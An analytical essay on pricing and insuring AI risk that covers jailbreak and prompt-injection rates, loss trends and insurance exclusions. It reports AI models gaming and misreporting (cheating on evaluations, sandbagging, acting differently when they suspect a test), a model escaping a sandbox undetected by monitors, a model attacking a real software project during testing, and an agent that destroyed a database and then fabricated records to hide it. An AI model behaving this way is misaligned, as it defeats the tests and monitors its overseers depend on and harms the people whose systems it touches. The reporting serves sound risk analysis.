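Developers have made their models much harder to attack. Red-teamers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one generation of models and several hours for the next, about a fortyfold increase, according to the UK government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025). But the red-teamers still got around the safeguards of every system they tested.

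Security tests often report the share of attacks that succeed, which depends on how many times the attacker tries. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched a public tracker in December 2026 that covers prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in text that a model reads. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. If every attempt on Gemini had the same independent chance of success, 2.3% in 15 attempts would imply about 79% in 1,000. If a few situations are easy to exploit and the rest are impossible, the figure would stay near 2.3%. An insurer would need to know which case is closer to the truth.

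A real attacker can also change methods between attempts. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, has noticed attackers writing long passages that look like code, which a model may mistake for real instructions. According to the tracker, safeguards against chemical and biological misuse become less effective when attackers keep trying.

They do not measure how criminals respond when one company improves its defences. Criminals might give up, or they might move to a company with a weaker model. If they moved, the first company's losses would fall, but an insurer that covered both companies would gain little. It is plausible that criminals would move, and the large gap between Gemini and Nemotron gives them an incentive to, but nobody has shown how often they do.

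### Users who stop checking

A safer system can cause more harm if people use it more. Suppose a company gives an AI agent 10,000 tasks a year and the agent makes a harmful error on one in 1,000, or ten errors a year. A better agent makes such an error on only one in 5,000, so the company gives it 100,000 tasks a year, and the number of errors rises to 20. If the company also stops checking the agent's work, each error may do more harm.

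Danielsson and Uthemann argue that users will depend increasingly on AI without understanding its limits, and that competition will push cautious banks to adopt it. They expect AI to be least reliable in a crisis, when decisions matter most and it has few past examples to learn from.

Some direct evidence of dependence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths. In procedures done without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the same time may explain the drop. It also did not test whether the doctors relied on the AI because it seemed safe.

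### Competitors who respond to each other

Developers might shorten safety testing when a rival is about to release a model, which would make the risk from one company's model depend partly on another company's plans. OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day in February 2026. The blog post *GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6* notes that Claude held the record on one coding benchmark for only 20 minutes before OpenAI's model beat it. The timing suggests that the companies watch each other closely, but it could be a coincidence, and it isn't evidence that either cut its testing short.

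Competitors can also slow each other down. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI #197*, Anthropic has taken some unilateral steps to pace AI development, and OpenAI has proposed a measure of progress that could help with pacing. People still disagree about whether rivals will slow down in response. If one developer pauses and the others use the time to catch up, the pause may reduce the total risk very little.

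### Models that suspect a test

Developers and governments test a model before release to estimate how often it will misbehave. The estimate is useful only if the model behaves much the same after release, but a model that detects a test may behave differently during it.

AISI published its latest evidence on 2 December 2026. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected. A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures:

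- In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs.
- In a simulated sandbox (a restricted computing environment) with the weakest protection, 45% of the escapes that Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without setting off an alarm. For earlier models the figure was below 15%.
- GPT-6 Astra solved a mathematics problem that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The hardest problem that earlier models could solve in this way would take the student about 6 minutes.

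The escape figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so the model escaped undetected in at most about 16% of all runs. AISI had turned off the model's safeguards, and the monitor could see only its actions, not its reasoning. Even so, the last two results matter for anyone who hopes that monitoring will make up for unreliable tests. Reading a model's reasoning reveals little if the model can do hard work without writing its reasoning down. Monitoring can also reduce how much reasoning there is to read, since OpenAI found that its agents wrote down much less of it when told they were being monitored.

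The 96% figure makes test results weaker evidence of how a model behaves in real use. Suppose testers run a model 1,000 times and see no harmful behaviour. If the runs are representative, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of the runs, only 40 show how it behaves without suspicion. With no harmful cases in those 40 runs, the testers can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 7%, even though nothing in the results looks wrong.

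This calculation is a worst case, because a model can consider whether it is in a test and still behave as it otherwise would. Several groups have tried to measure how much suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour.

### Which way the error goes

A common worry is that models behave better when they suspect a test. *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* (The Decoder, 2025) describes a joint study by OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research in which researchers edited models' written reasoning. The models broke rules covertly more often when the researchers removed the idea that the situation was a test, and less often when they added it. Special training had cut one model's rate of covert actions from 13.0% to 0.4%, but it also made the model mention tests more often, so part of the improvement may disappear in real use.

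peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried a simpler intervention on a task that tempted models to cheat. Adding one line to the prompt, which described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, cut cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). The result comes from a single task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it tentative.

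OpenAI found the opposite pattern in November 2026. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings, then compared the results with similar cases from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did 10 to 37 percentage points worse in the test than in real use. The models mentioned being evaluated in 57% to 84% of test runs and 5% to 24% of real cases.

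The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain some of this gap. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warnings for an attack. Hsu and Arnesen note that they could only roughly match the test cases to real ones, and that six models is a small sample.

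So a developer cannot simply add a safety margin to its test results, because it does not know which way they are wrong. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, makes a related complaint about Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reported that the model's awareness of being tested shaped a choice it made in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, but said little about whether this awareness made those choices better or worse.

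Tests of ability have the same problem, because models can score too high by cheating or too low by "sandbagging", which means deliberately underperforming. *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that AISI ran five leading models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks and found that all five cheated. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report raises the possibility that a model might sandbag to improve its chances of release or to face less monitoring.

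A test can show that a model is willing to do something harmful, even if it cannot show how often the model will do it in real use. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the July 2026 incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during an AISI test. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers not to dismiss such behaviour on the grounds that the model thought it was in a simulation.

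### Repairs and pauses

Some feedback reduces risk. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that it had paused internal use of a new model after incidents during long tasks, then built tests from the failures it had seen. It said that improving the model's results on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. This is a company's account of its own work, but it suggests that tests based on real failures can avoid some of the problems of artificial tests. After its own July incident, AISI (2026) strengthened the security, isolation and monitoring of its tests.

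Patching works in the same direction. Organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July 2026, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). An analyst at the consulting firm Booz Allen used one of the models to review eight working systems in 12 days, a job that would previously have taken a larger team several months. But these findings protect people only once the flaws are fixed, and Anthropic has not published the share that have been. It expects human checking of the flaws to become a bottleneck.

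An insurer that relies on past losses can also overestimate a risk whose cause has since been fixed. Irregular, for example, has fixed the error that let models from Anthropic, Google and Meta reach the internet during tests, so an insurer that based its premiums on those break-ins would be charging for a fault that no longer exists.

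## Risks that change faster than the loss record

An insurer that goes on charging for a repaired fault overestimates the risk. The opposite mistake is easier to make with AI, because most past losses come from a time when models could do less and fewer people used them. Five things can make an AI loss record out of date, even if nobody reacts to it:

- what models can do
- how much people use them
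- what people use them for
- how large the worst loss can be
- how much damage society can absorb

AI use and reported AI incidents do not grow at the same rate. Between 2023 and 2025, for example, use grew much faster, so a forecaster who fitted one trend to both would have been badly wrong about at least one.

### What models can do

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on software, machine-learning and security tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI agent, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish several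 times faster than people.

The horizon has grown exponentially, but the rate depends on the release date from which the trend is measured. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it doubled every 196 days for models released since 2019 and every 89 days for those released since 2024. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's latest estimate as of October 2026, a doubling time of 129 days for models released since 2023 (95% interval 104 to 158). At that rate, the horizon grows about sevenfold a year.

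The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR happened to give the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

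The strongest models are also close to the limit of what METR's older tasks can measure, because only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. Cheating by the models makes measurement harder still. Metavert reports that METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. At a doubling time of 129 days, that gap equals at least 19 months of progress.

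In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. It also warns that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that exponential growth continued on some abilities, but that models remained weaker at work that needs judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

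Real work is harder than these tests. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the tasks AI can complete inside OpenAI are much shorter than the benchmark suggests, and that their length at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart predicted. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By contrast, METR's corrected estimate is that Claude Opus 4.6, a public model released eight months earlier, succeeds half the time on test tasks that would take a person about 12 hours.

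Naam is right about the level, but OpenAI's figures show rapid growth at lower success rates. In March, agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks, and in October they completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. At a fixed success rate of 23%, task length therefore more than doubled in seven months. METR's trend implies roughly a tripling over the same period.

The pace of improvement can change too. METR also studied Anthropic's internal research, and The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI finds acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and warns that it may not extend to other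 work.

Whether a longer task horizon leads to more losses depends partly on which tasks people give the agent. If a company keeps giving its agent one-hour tasks, a better model should fail less often. If the company gives it longer tasks as soon as it can complete half of them, the failure rate stays at 50%, and each failure may involve a day's work instead of an hour's.

### If losses doubled every four months

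Suppose a certain kind of loss becomes twice as common every four months, and an insurer recorded 12 of these losses in the past year. The rate doubles three times a year, so the insurer should expect 8 times as many losses next year, or 96.

An insurer that used a three-year average would do much worse than one that used only last year. It would typically have seen 12 losses last year, one or two the year before, and probably none the year before that. Next year's total would be 21 times the average of about 4.6 a year. A ten-year average would be too low by a factor of 70. Each extra year of data makes the estimate worse here, although actuaries normally want more years because they reduce the effect of random variation.

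Discarding the old data helps only up to a point. In the most recent month, the insurer would expect to see about 2.2 losses. Multiplying by twelve gives an annual estimate of 26, which is still too low by a factor of almost four. With so few losses, the estimate also depends heavily on chance, and the probability that the month would contain no losses is 11%.

An insurer could instead fit a trend, but it would need to know the doubling time. The table shows the same calculation for several growth rates.

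| Doubling time | What grew at this rate | Next year's losses, compared with last year's | Compared with the average of the last three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | AI incidents, 2023–2025 (Trout and colleagues) | 2 times | 3.4 times |
| 196 days | Task length, models since 2019 | 3.6 times | 8 times |
| 129 days | Task length, models since 2023 | 7 times | 18 times |
| 4 months | The illustration | 8 times | 21 times |
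| 89 days | Task length, models since 2024 | 17 times | 49 times |

Only the first row describes incidents, and there is no evidence that AI losses have grown as fast as task length. But even if losses only doubled each year, a three-year average would understate the next year's losses by a factor of more than three.

### A jump in hacking ability

A fitted trend also fails if progress jumps. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and found that Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). An insurer that had extrapolated this trend correctly would have expected such a model in about November 2026.

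The jump was in exploit development, which means turning a known software flaw into a working attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests whether models can carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. Mythos Preview completed one simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had completed it before. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. If every step of an attack has to work, models can get steadily better at the steps for years before any model causes a loss.

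It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. At 21 organisations that Epoch AI tracked, reports of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for companies to search their software with the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a widely used program that people had already checked with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

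Anthropic at first gave the model only to selected organisations, so the jump in ability did not immediately lead to a surge in attacks. Epoch AI thinks that if such abilities became widely available, companies would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks. A loss record from before April 2026 does not show whether companies could fix them that quickly.

### More use, fewer incidents per use

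AI use has also grown quickly. Trout and colleagues report that business spending on frontier AI grew by more than 300% in 2025. They also say that a company's use tends to jump when it moves from a trial to everyday operation, so a customer's exposure could multiply within one policy year. OpenAI is not a typical company, but its median researcher's daily use of AI agents rose by 62% between September and October 2026, to $2,400 worth at list prices.

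More use gives AI more chances to go wrong, so Trout and colleagues tried to build an equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. They made two indexes, each the average of several series set to 1 in 2023:

- The incident index combines public incident reports, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, such as banned accounts and reports of child abuse material.
- The usage index combines user numbers for ChatGPT and Gemini, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text that models process, and business spending on access to models, which counts twice.

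From 2023 to 2025, incidents about doubled each year, while usage grew about 4.5-fold each year. Over the two years, incidents rose about 4-fold and usage about 20-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

This is some of the best evidence that AI is becoming safer to use. No single series accounts for the fall, which stayed between 69% and 89% when Trout and colleagues left out each series in turn. But they call the result directional, and the incident index has serious weaknesses. It covers only three years, lacks some of the 2023 data, and adds together actual harms, harms that a company prevented, and allegations in court. A company that gets better at catching misuse will appear to have more incidents. Public reports of failures may decline even if failures don't, because journalists may stop covering them once they become routine.

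Even lawsuits are hard to count. Trout and colleagues used a database in which relevant suits roughly tripled in two years, and they kept 173 cases for the whole period. They also cite a count of about 800 suits by US consumers in 2025 alone, up 140% in one year.

The choice of exposure unit, the quantity by which incidents are divided, matters at least as much.

| Incidents | Divided by | Growth in incidents | Growth in exposure | Change in incidents per unit |
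|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public reports, 2023–2025 | Years | About 2-fold | None | Up about 100% |
| Public reports, 2023–2025 | Business spending on model access | About 2-fold | 25-fold | Down 91% |
| Lawsuits, 2023–2025 | Business spending on model access | About 3-fold | 25-fold | Down 88% |
| Both full indexes, 2023–2025 | Usage index | 3.8-fold | 19-fold | Down 80% |
| OpenAI's moderation actions and reports, 2024–2025 | ChatGPT messages | 5.1-fold | 5.8-fold | Down 12.5% |

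Only the last row compares incidents and use at the same company, and it shows the smallest improvement. But it covers just one year, and OpenAI may have become better at detecting misuse.

A mile of driving in 2023 was much like a mile in 1994, but a unit of AI use can change completely in two years. Suppose an AI tool once processed 1,000 words per task and failed on 1% of tasks. A newer version processes 100,000 words per task, because it reasons at length before it acts, and fails on 2%. Failures per word have fallen by 98%, but failures per task have doubled, and the customer will care more about that.

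The right unit depends on what the figure is for. A developer needs failures per comparable task to tell whether its model is improving. An insurer that charges each company a flat premium needs losses per company. If each company's use grows by 350% a year and incidents per use fall by 56%, claims per company still roughly double. For society as a whole, the total matters, and it rose throughout the period.

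### Clean tests on the wrong tasks

A company can learn about a new model without waiting for losses by testing it. If the model passes every test, there is a simple way to estimate how bad it could still be. Let p be the true failure rate. The chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect score:

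p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 tests without a failure, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. After 3,000, the limit is 0.1%.

The rule holds only for the mix of tasks in the tests. Engineers call the mix that a system meets in real use its operational profile, and Tunctürk and colleagues write the overall failure rate as a sum over the kinds of task:

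Overall failure rate = p₁θ₁ + p₂θ₂ + … + p_Kθ_K

Here p₁ is the share of actual use made up of the first kind of task, θ₁ is the failure rate on it, and K is the number of kinds. A change in the shares changes the total even if the model stays the same.

Suppose a model has passed 3,000 tests, so the company puts its failure rate below 0.1%. Customers then start using it for a new task, which makes up 2% of traffic and fails 10% of the time. Even if the model never fails at anything else, its overall failure rate is now 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.2%, twice the company's estimated maximum. Running 30,000 tests on the old tasks would make the company more confident in its estimate but wouldn't correct the error, whereas 300 tests of the new task would reveal about 30 failures.

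The effect was large in Tunctürk and colleagues' test of models that list chemicals' hazard warnings. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, made no mistakes in 20 runs on substances with one warning, but 30 mistakes in 70 runs (43%) on substances with several. A tester who tried only the substances with one warning would have concluded, by the rule of three, that the failure rate was below about 15%. Even that estimate would have been too confident, because the 20 runs covered only two substances, ten times each, and so were not independent.

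Larger models also fail unevenly. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a time horizon of a little over two hours. Of the tasks about that long, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company whose work fell in the first group would think the model was perfect.

Companies could check whether their tests match real use by logging what customers ask for. Tunctürk and colleagues suggest a way to allow for the log's limited size. If m of M logged requests are of a certain kind, that kind's share of all requests lies between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where s is a small number that represents how little the company knew beforehand. With s = 2, if none of 100 logged requests are of that kind, its share could still be as high as about 2%. But this works only if future customers resemble past ones, and a log from before a new feature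 launched, for example, will not contain requests that use it.

OpenAI's figures illustrate how much a change in the tasks given to AI agents could affect how often they fail. Its agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models to users. If a team using these agents went from 80% monitoring and 20% coding to the reverse, its share of unfinished tasks would rise from 32% to 64%, even though the agents hadn't changed. An unfinished task is not necessarily a loss, but a change in the mix of tasks can alter the rate of harmful errors in the same way.

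### The largest loss so far

Trout and colleagues argue that the worst losses from AI are growing. Their first example is Air Canada's chatbot, which invented a refund policy in 2022. In 2025 Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, was suing Google, claiming it had lost contracts worth tens of millions of dollars because of false statements in Google's AI search results. Families have also brought wrongful-death suits against AI companies, and Trout and colleagues think each could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

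The largest of many losses tends to be bigger than the largest of a few, so a rising record is weaker evidence than it looks that individual losses are becoming more severe. Suppose losses follow a heavy-tailed distribution in which losses of at least twice a given size are half as common. The largest of 400 losses will then typically be four times as large as the largest of 100, even though the distribution is the same. Incidents roughly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, so the increase in number alone could have quadrupled the largest loss.

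The increase from a refund to tens of millions of dollars is much more than fourfold. But these are a few striking cases rather than a sample, and the larger amounts are claims or possible awards, not payments. The better reason to expect larger losses is that companies now let AI systems do more. A chatbot can give a customer wrong information, but an agent with access to a database can destroy it. Replit's coding agent destroyed a database after someone told it to freeze all changes, then made up about 4,000 records to hide the damage.

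This also makes the fall in incidents per use less reassuring. If incidents per use fall by 80% while the average loss per incident rises tenfold, the expected loss per use doubles. The index cannot rule this out, because it counts a banned account and a death as one incident each.

### How much society can absorb

The same loss does more harm to a society that is less able to recover. Trout and colleagues estimate that an AI disaster with around $100 billion of direct damage could cost the United States several trillion dollars of output over five years if insurers withdrew cover, investors pulled out and companies stopped adopting AI. Most of that loss would depend on how well the economy coped, so a model fitted to direct damage would miss it.

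The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes declining resilience the centre of an argument about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse in what humanity can achieve. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways that AI could cause such a catastrophe:

- In the decisive version, the catastrophe is sudden. A superintelligent AI pursues a goal that conflicts with human survival and takes control, for example. Most writing about existential risk from AI describes something like this.
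- In the accumulative version, many smaller harms gradually weaken the systems that society relies on, until a shock that it could once have survived causes a collapse.

The smaller harms include manipulation, false information, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and job losses, which people already discuss as AI ethics. Each might be serious without threatening civilisation, but Kasirzadeh is concerned that they interact. For instance, false information might weaken trust in government, which would make it harder to respond to a cyberattack or a financial crisis.

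In the standard model's terms, the frequency and severity of shocks can stay the same while the amount that society can absorb falls. Suppose shocks cost $100 billion on average and follow an exponential distribution, so very large ones are extremely rare. If society can absorb $1 trillion, about one shock in 22,000 exceeds the limit. If that capacity halves, about one in 150 does. With the heavy-tailed distribution from the previous example, halving the capacity would only double the chance that a shock exceeds the limit, though that chance would usually be much higher to begin with.

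One objection to Kasirzadeh's argument is that societies repair themselves. Suppose that each year AI does 5 points of damage to institutions and people repair a fifth of the accumulated damage. The total levels off at 25 points. If people repair only a tenth, it levels off at 50. A society that collapses at 40 points would be safe in the first case and collapse after about 15 years in the second, though the record of new damage would be the same in both. Kasirzadeh's argument therefore depends less on how much harm AI does than on whether AI also weakens people's ability to repair the harm.

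There is some evidence that AI reduces resilience and some that it increases it. After Polish hospitals introduced AI, their doctors found fewer precancerous growths when working without it, so they may be less able to cope if it fails. But organisations have used AI to find many thousands of software flaws, and each fix makes the next attack easier to withstand. Neither example is strong evidence of whether whole societies are becoming more or less resilient.

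Weakened institutions are also far from an unrecoverable collapse. Countries have recovered from wars, depressions and revolutions that destroyed most of their institutions. A critic could accept that AI will cause a great deal of accumulating damage and still expect the result to be terrible but temporary. Kasirzadeh needs a reason to think recovery would fail everywhere. One possible reason is that modern economies are so closely linked that a collapse in one country could spread to the rest.

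The two versions may also be hard to separate. The accumulative version ends with a triggering event, and a weakened society would be less able to stop an AI system that tried to take control. Toby Ord, whose work Kasirzadeh uses to define the decisive view, describes an existential catastrophe as the single moment at which humanity fails. By that definition, the final shock could count as the catastrophe and the earlier damage as one of its causes. The distinction would still matter for prevention, because stopping a sudden takeover requires different measures from keeping courts, markets and hospitals working.

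The most practical difficulty is that nobody knows where the point of collapse lies. Kasirzadeh says setting such thresholds would take historical evidence, expert judgement and regular monitoring, but leaves the task to others. A society that is coping well and one close to collapse could have the same loss record, so telling them apart requires a measure of resilience.

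## How insurers have responded

If AI losses are correlated and change quickly, insurers should be reluctant to cover them, because insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk. The cover they sell is therefore some evidence of which AI risks they think they can price. But most of the cover that businesses now have for AI is unintentional, and insurers have reasons besides correlation to withdraw it.

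### Cover that nobody priced

With affirmative coverage, an insurer explicitly agrees to pay for losses from a named AI risk, while an exclusion states that the policy doesn't cover them. Coverage is silent when the policy doesn't mention AI, so the insurer may have to pay for an AI loss because nothing in the wording rules it out.

Silent coverage is common because business policies are broad. General liability insurance covers harm from an "occurrence", which roughly means an accident, and directors' insurance covers "wrongful acts". National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* gives the example of a faulty AI transcription tool that leads a hospital to order the wrong dose. The patient's injury would be treated as an ordinary medical claim, which the hospital's policy should cover unless it has an AI exclusion.

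Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent coverage. Insurers mostly set premiums for that coverage without collecting data on how their customers use AI.

Customers don't know whether they are covered either. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the databases of PocketOS, a software company, in nine seconds. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) points out that cyber policies are written for losses caused by an intruder. This agent had valid credentials, so a cyber policy might not pay.

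Insurers had the same problem with cyberattacks. After the NotPetya malware spread in 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers argued until January 2024 over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to roughly $1.4 billion of losses. CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes the dispute in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). In 2019 Lloyd's of London told its members to state whether each policy covered or excluded cyber losses. CSIS wants regulators to require the same for AI, as do Trout and colleagues.

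### The 2026 exclusions

The Insurance Services Office, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, writes standard wording that many US insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced three optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. National Law Review describes what each one removes from coverage.

| Form | Losses from generative AI that it excludes |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
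| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from a company's products or completed work |

The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create content or responses. Trout and colleagues object that the definition treats a program that drafts text and an agent that moves money as the same risk. In July 2026 Verisk confirmed that it was drafting separate exclusions for agents.

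More than 60 insurance groups have filed for AI exclusions, and state regulators have approved over 80% of requests, according to CSIS. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 generative AI exclusions filed for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026. The number of filings is a poor measure of how many businesses have lost cover, because a filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't require it to. AIG, for example, told regulators that it had no plans to use its exclusion yet.

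Some insurers have gone further than the standard forms. W. R. Berkley's exclusion applies to any claim arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone. A business could lose its cover because the person suing it mentioned AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm. This breadth may hurt insurers in court, because courts interpret ambiguous wording against the insurer and a definition that also covers predictive text is open to challenge. Courts have not yet tested these exclusions.

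### One large loss or a thousand at once

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon explained insurers' caution in a 2025 interview with the Financial Times. According to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*, he thinks the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from one company's faulty AI agent, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused a thousand or ten thousand losses at once.

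An insurer can cap a single loss with a policy limit and share it with other insurers. Limits help much less when many customers claim at once. If 1,000 companies each have $25 million of cover and a fault at one provider exhausts every policy, insurers owe $25 billion.

Correlation also raises the price of cover, because insurers must hold capital for the worst year. In the earlier example of a thousand deployments, each has a 1% chance of losing $1 million. Suppose investors want 8% a year on the capital they put at risk. If losses are independent, about $11 million of capital on top of the expected losses is enough in all but about one year in a thousand, and the premium, ignoring expenses, is about $10,900 per deployment. With the shared fault that appears one year in fifty and hits half the deployments, the insurer needs about $490 million of capital. The premium rises to about $49,000,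 which few businesses would pay to cover an expected loss of $10,000.

The wording of an exclusion gives some idea of the insurer's reason for it. An insurer worried only about correlation could cover one chatbot's mistake and exclude events that hit many customers at once. Chubb has done roughly this, agreeing to cover certain AI incidents but not "widespread" ones. Berkley excludes both kinds of loss, so correlation can't be its only reason.

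Several other explanations are plausible:

- **Unpredictable losses.** Mosaic, a specialist insurer, won't cover large language models because it considers their output too unpredictable, which would be a problem even with one customer.
- **Legal uncertainty.** Insurers don't know how courts will apply old wording to AI agents.
- **Missing data.** The reinsurance broker Lockton Re found in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not model or price AI risks at all.
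- **New products.** Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects companies that lose cover to buy it back separately.

The thousands of filings are therefore weak evidence about correlation, much weaker than the narrower exclusions for widespread events or for failures at an AI provider.

Insurers also have to decide what counts as one loss. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 people the same wrong answer, each answer costs the company $5,000, and the policy pays only the part of each loss above $50,000. The insurer pays nothing if these are separate losses, but $4.95 million if they are one. Billions of dollars once depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI policies should specify, for example, whether similar hallucinations caused by one bad dataset count as one loss.

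### What insurers say they will cover

A small market for affirmative coverage has developed alongside the exclusions. Armilla sells AI liability policies with limits up to $25 million. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) and Munich Re offer up to $50 million. Cowbell has announced a policy for small and medium-sized US businesses that use AI agents, available from January 2027. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that the policy can cover agents that exceed their authority or send money to the wrong place.

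Leung and colleagues mapped this market as of May 2026. They listed 55 AI threats and 26 insurance items: 14 AI products, six ordinary types of policy and six sets of exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 pairings of threat and item, using public materials.

| Insurers' public position | Combinations | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 243 | 52.7% |
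| Silent or unclear | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
| None, or not applicable | 969 | – |

The 52.7% figure overstates how common cover is. Insurers rarely publish their contracts, so Leung and colleagues counted a risk as covered if a product page named it, and they describe the result as an upper bound. The figure is also high because more than half the items were products designed to cover AI. The Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, compared 14 AI risks with eight ordinary types of corporate insurance and classed about 80% of the combinations as excluded.

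AI insurance contracts can cover much less than insurers advertise. Bloomberg Law notes that some policies cover a model only if the customer has declared it and uses it for the declared purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain, which might rule out most language models.

Hallucination drew one of the broadest responses from insurers, with eight products that claim to cover it. Leung and colleagues treat hallucination losses as largely independent of one another and note that contracts cap their size. They also judge that insurers can cover model drift, in which a system's accuracy declines as the cases it handles move away from its training data.

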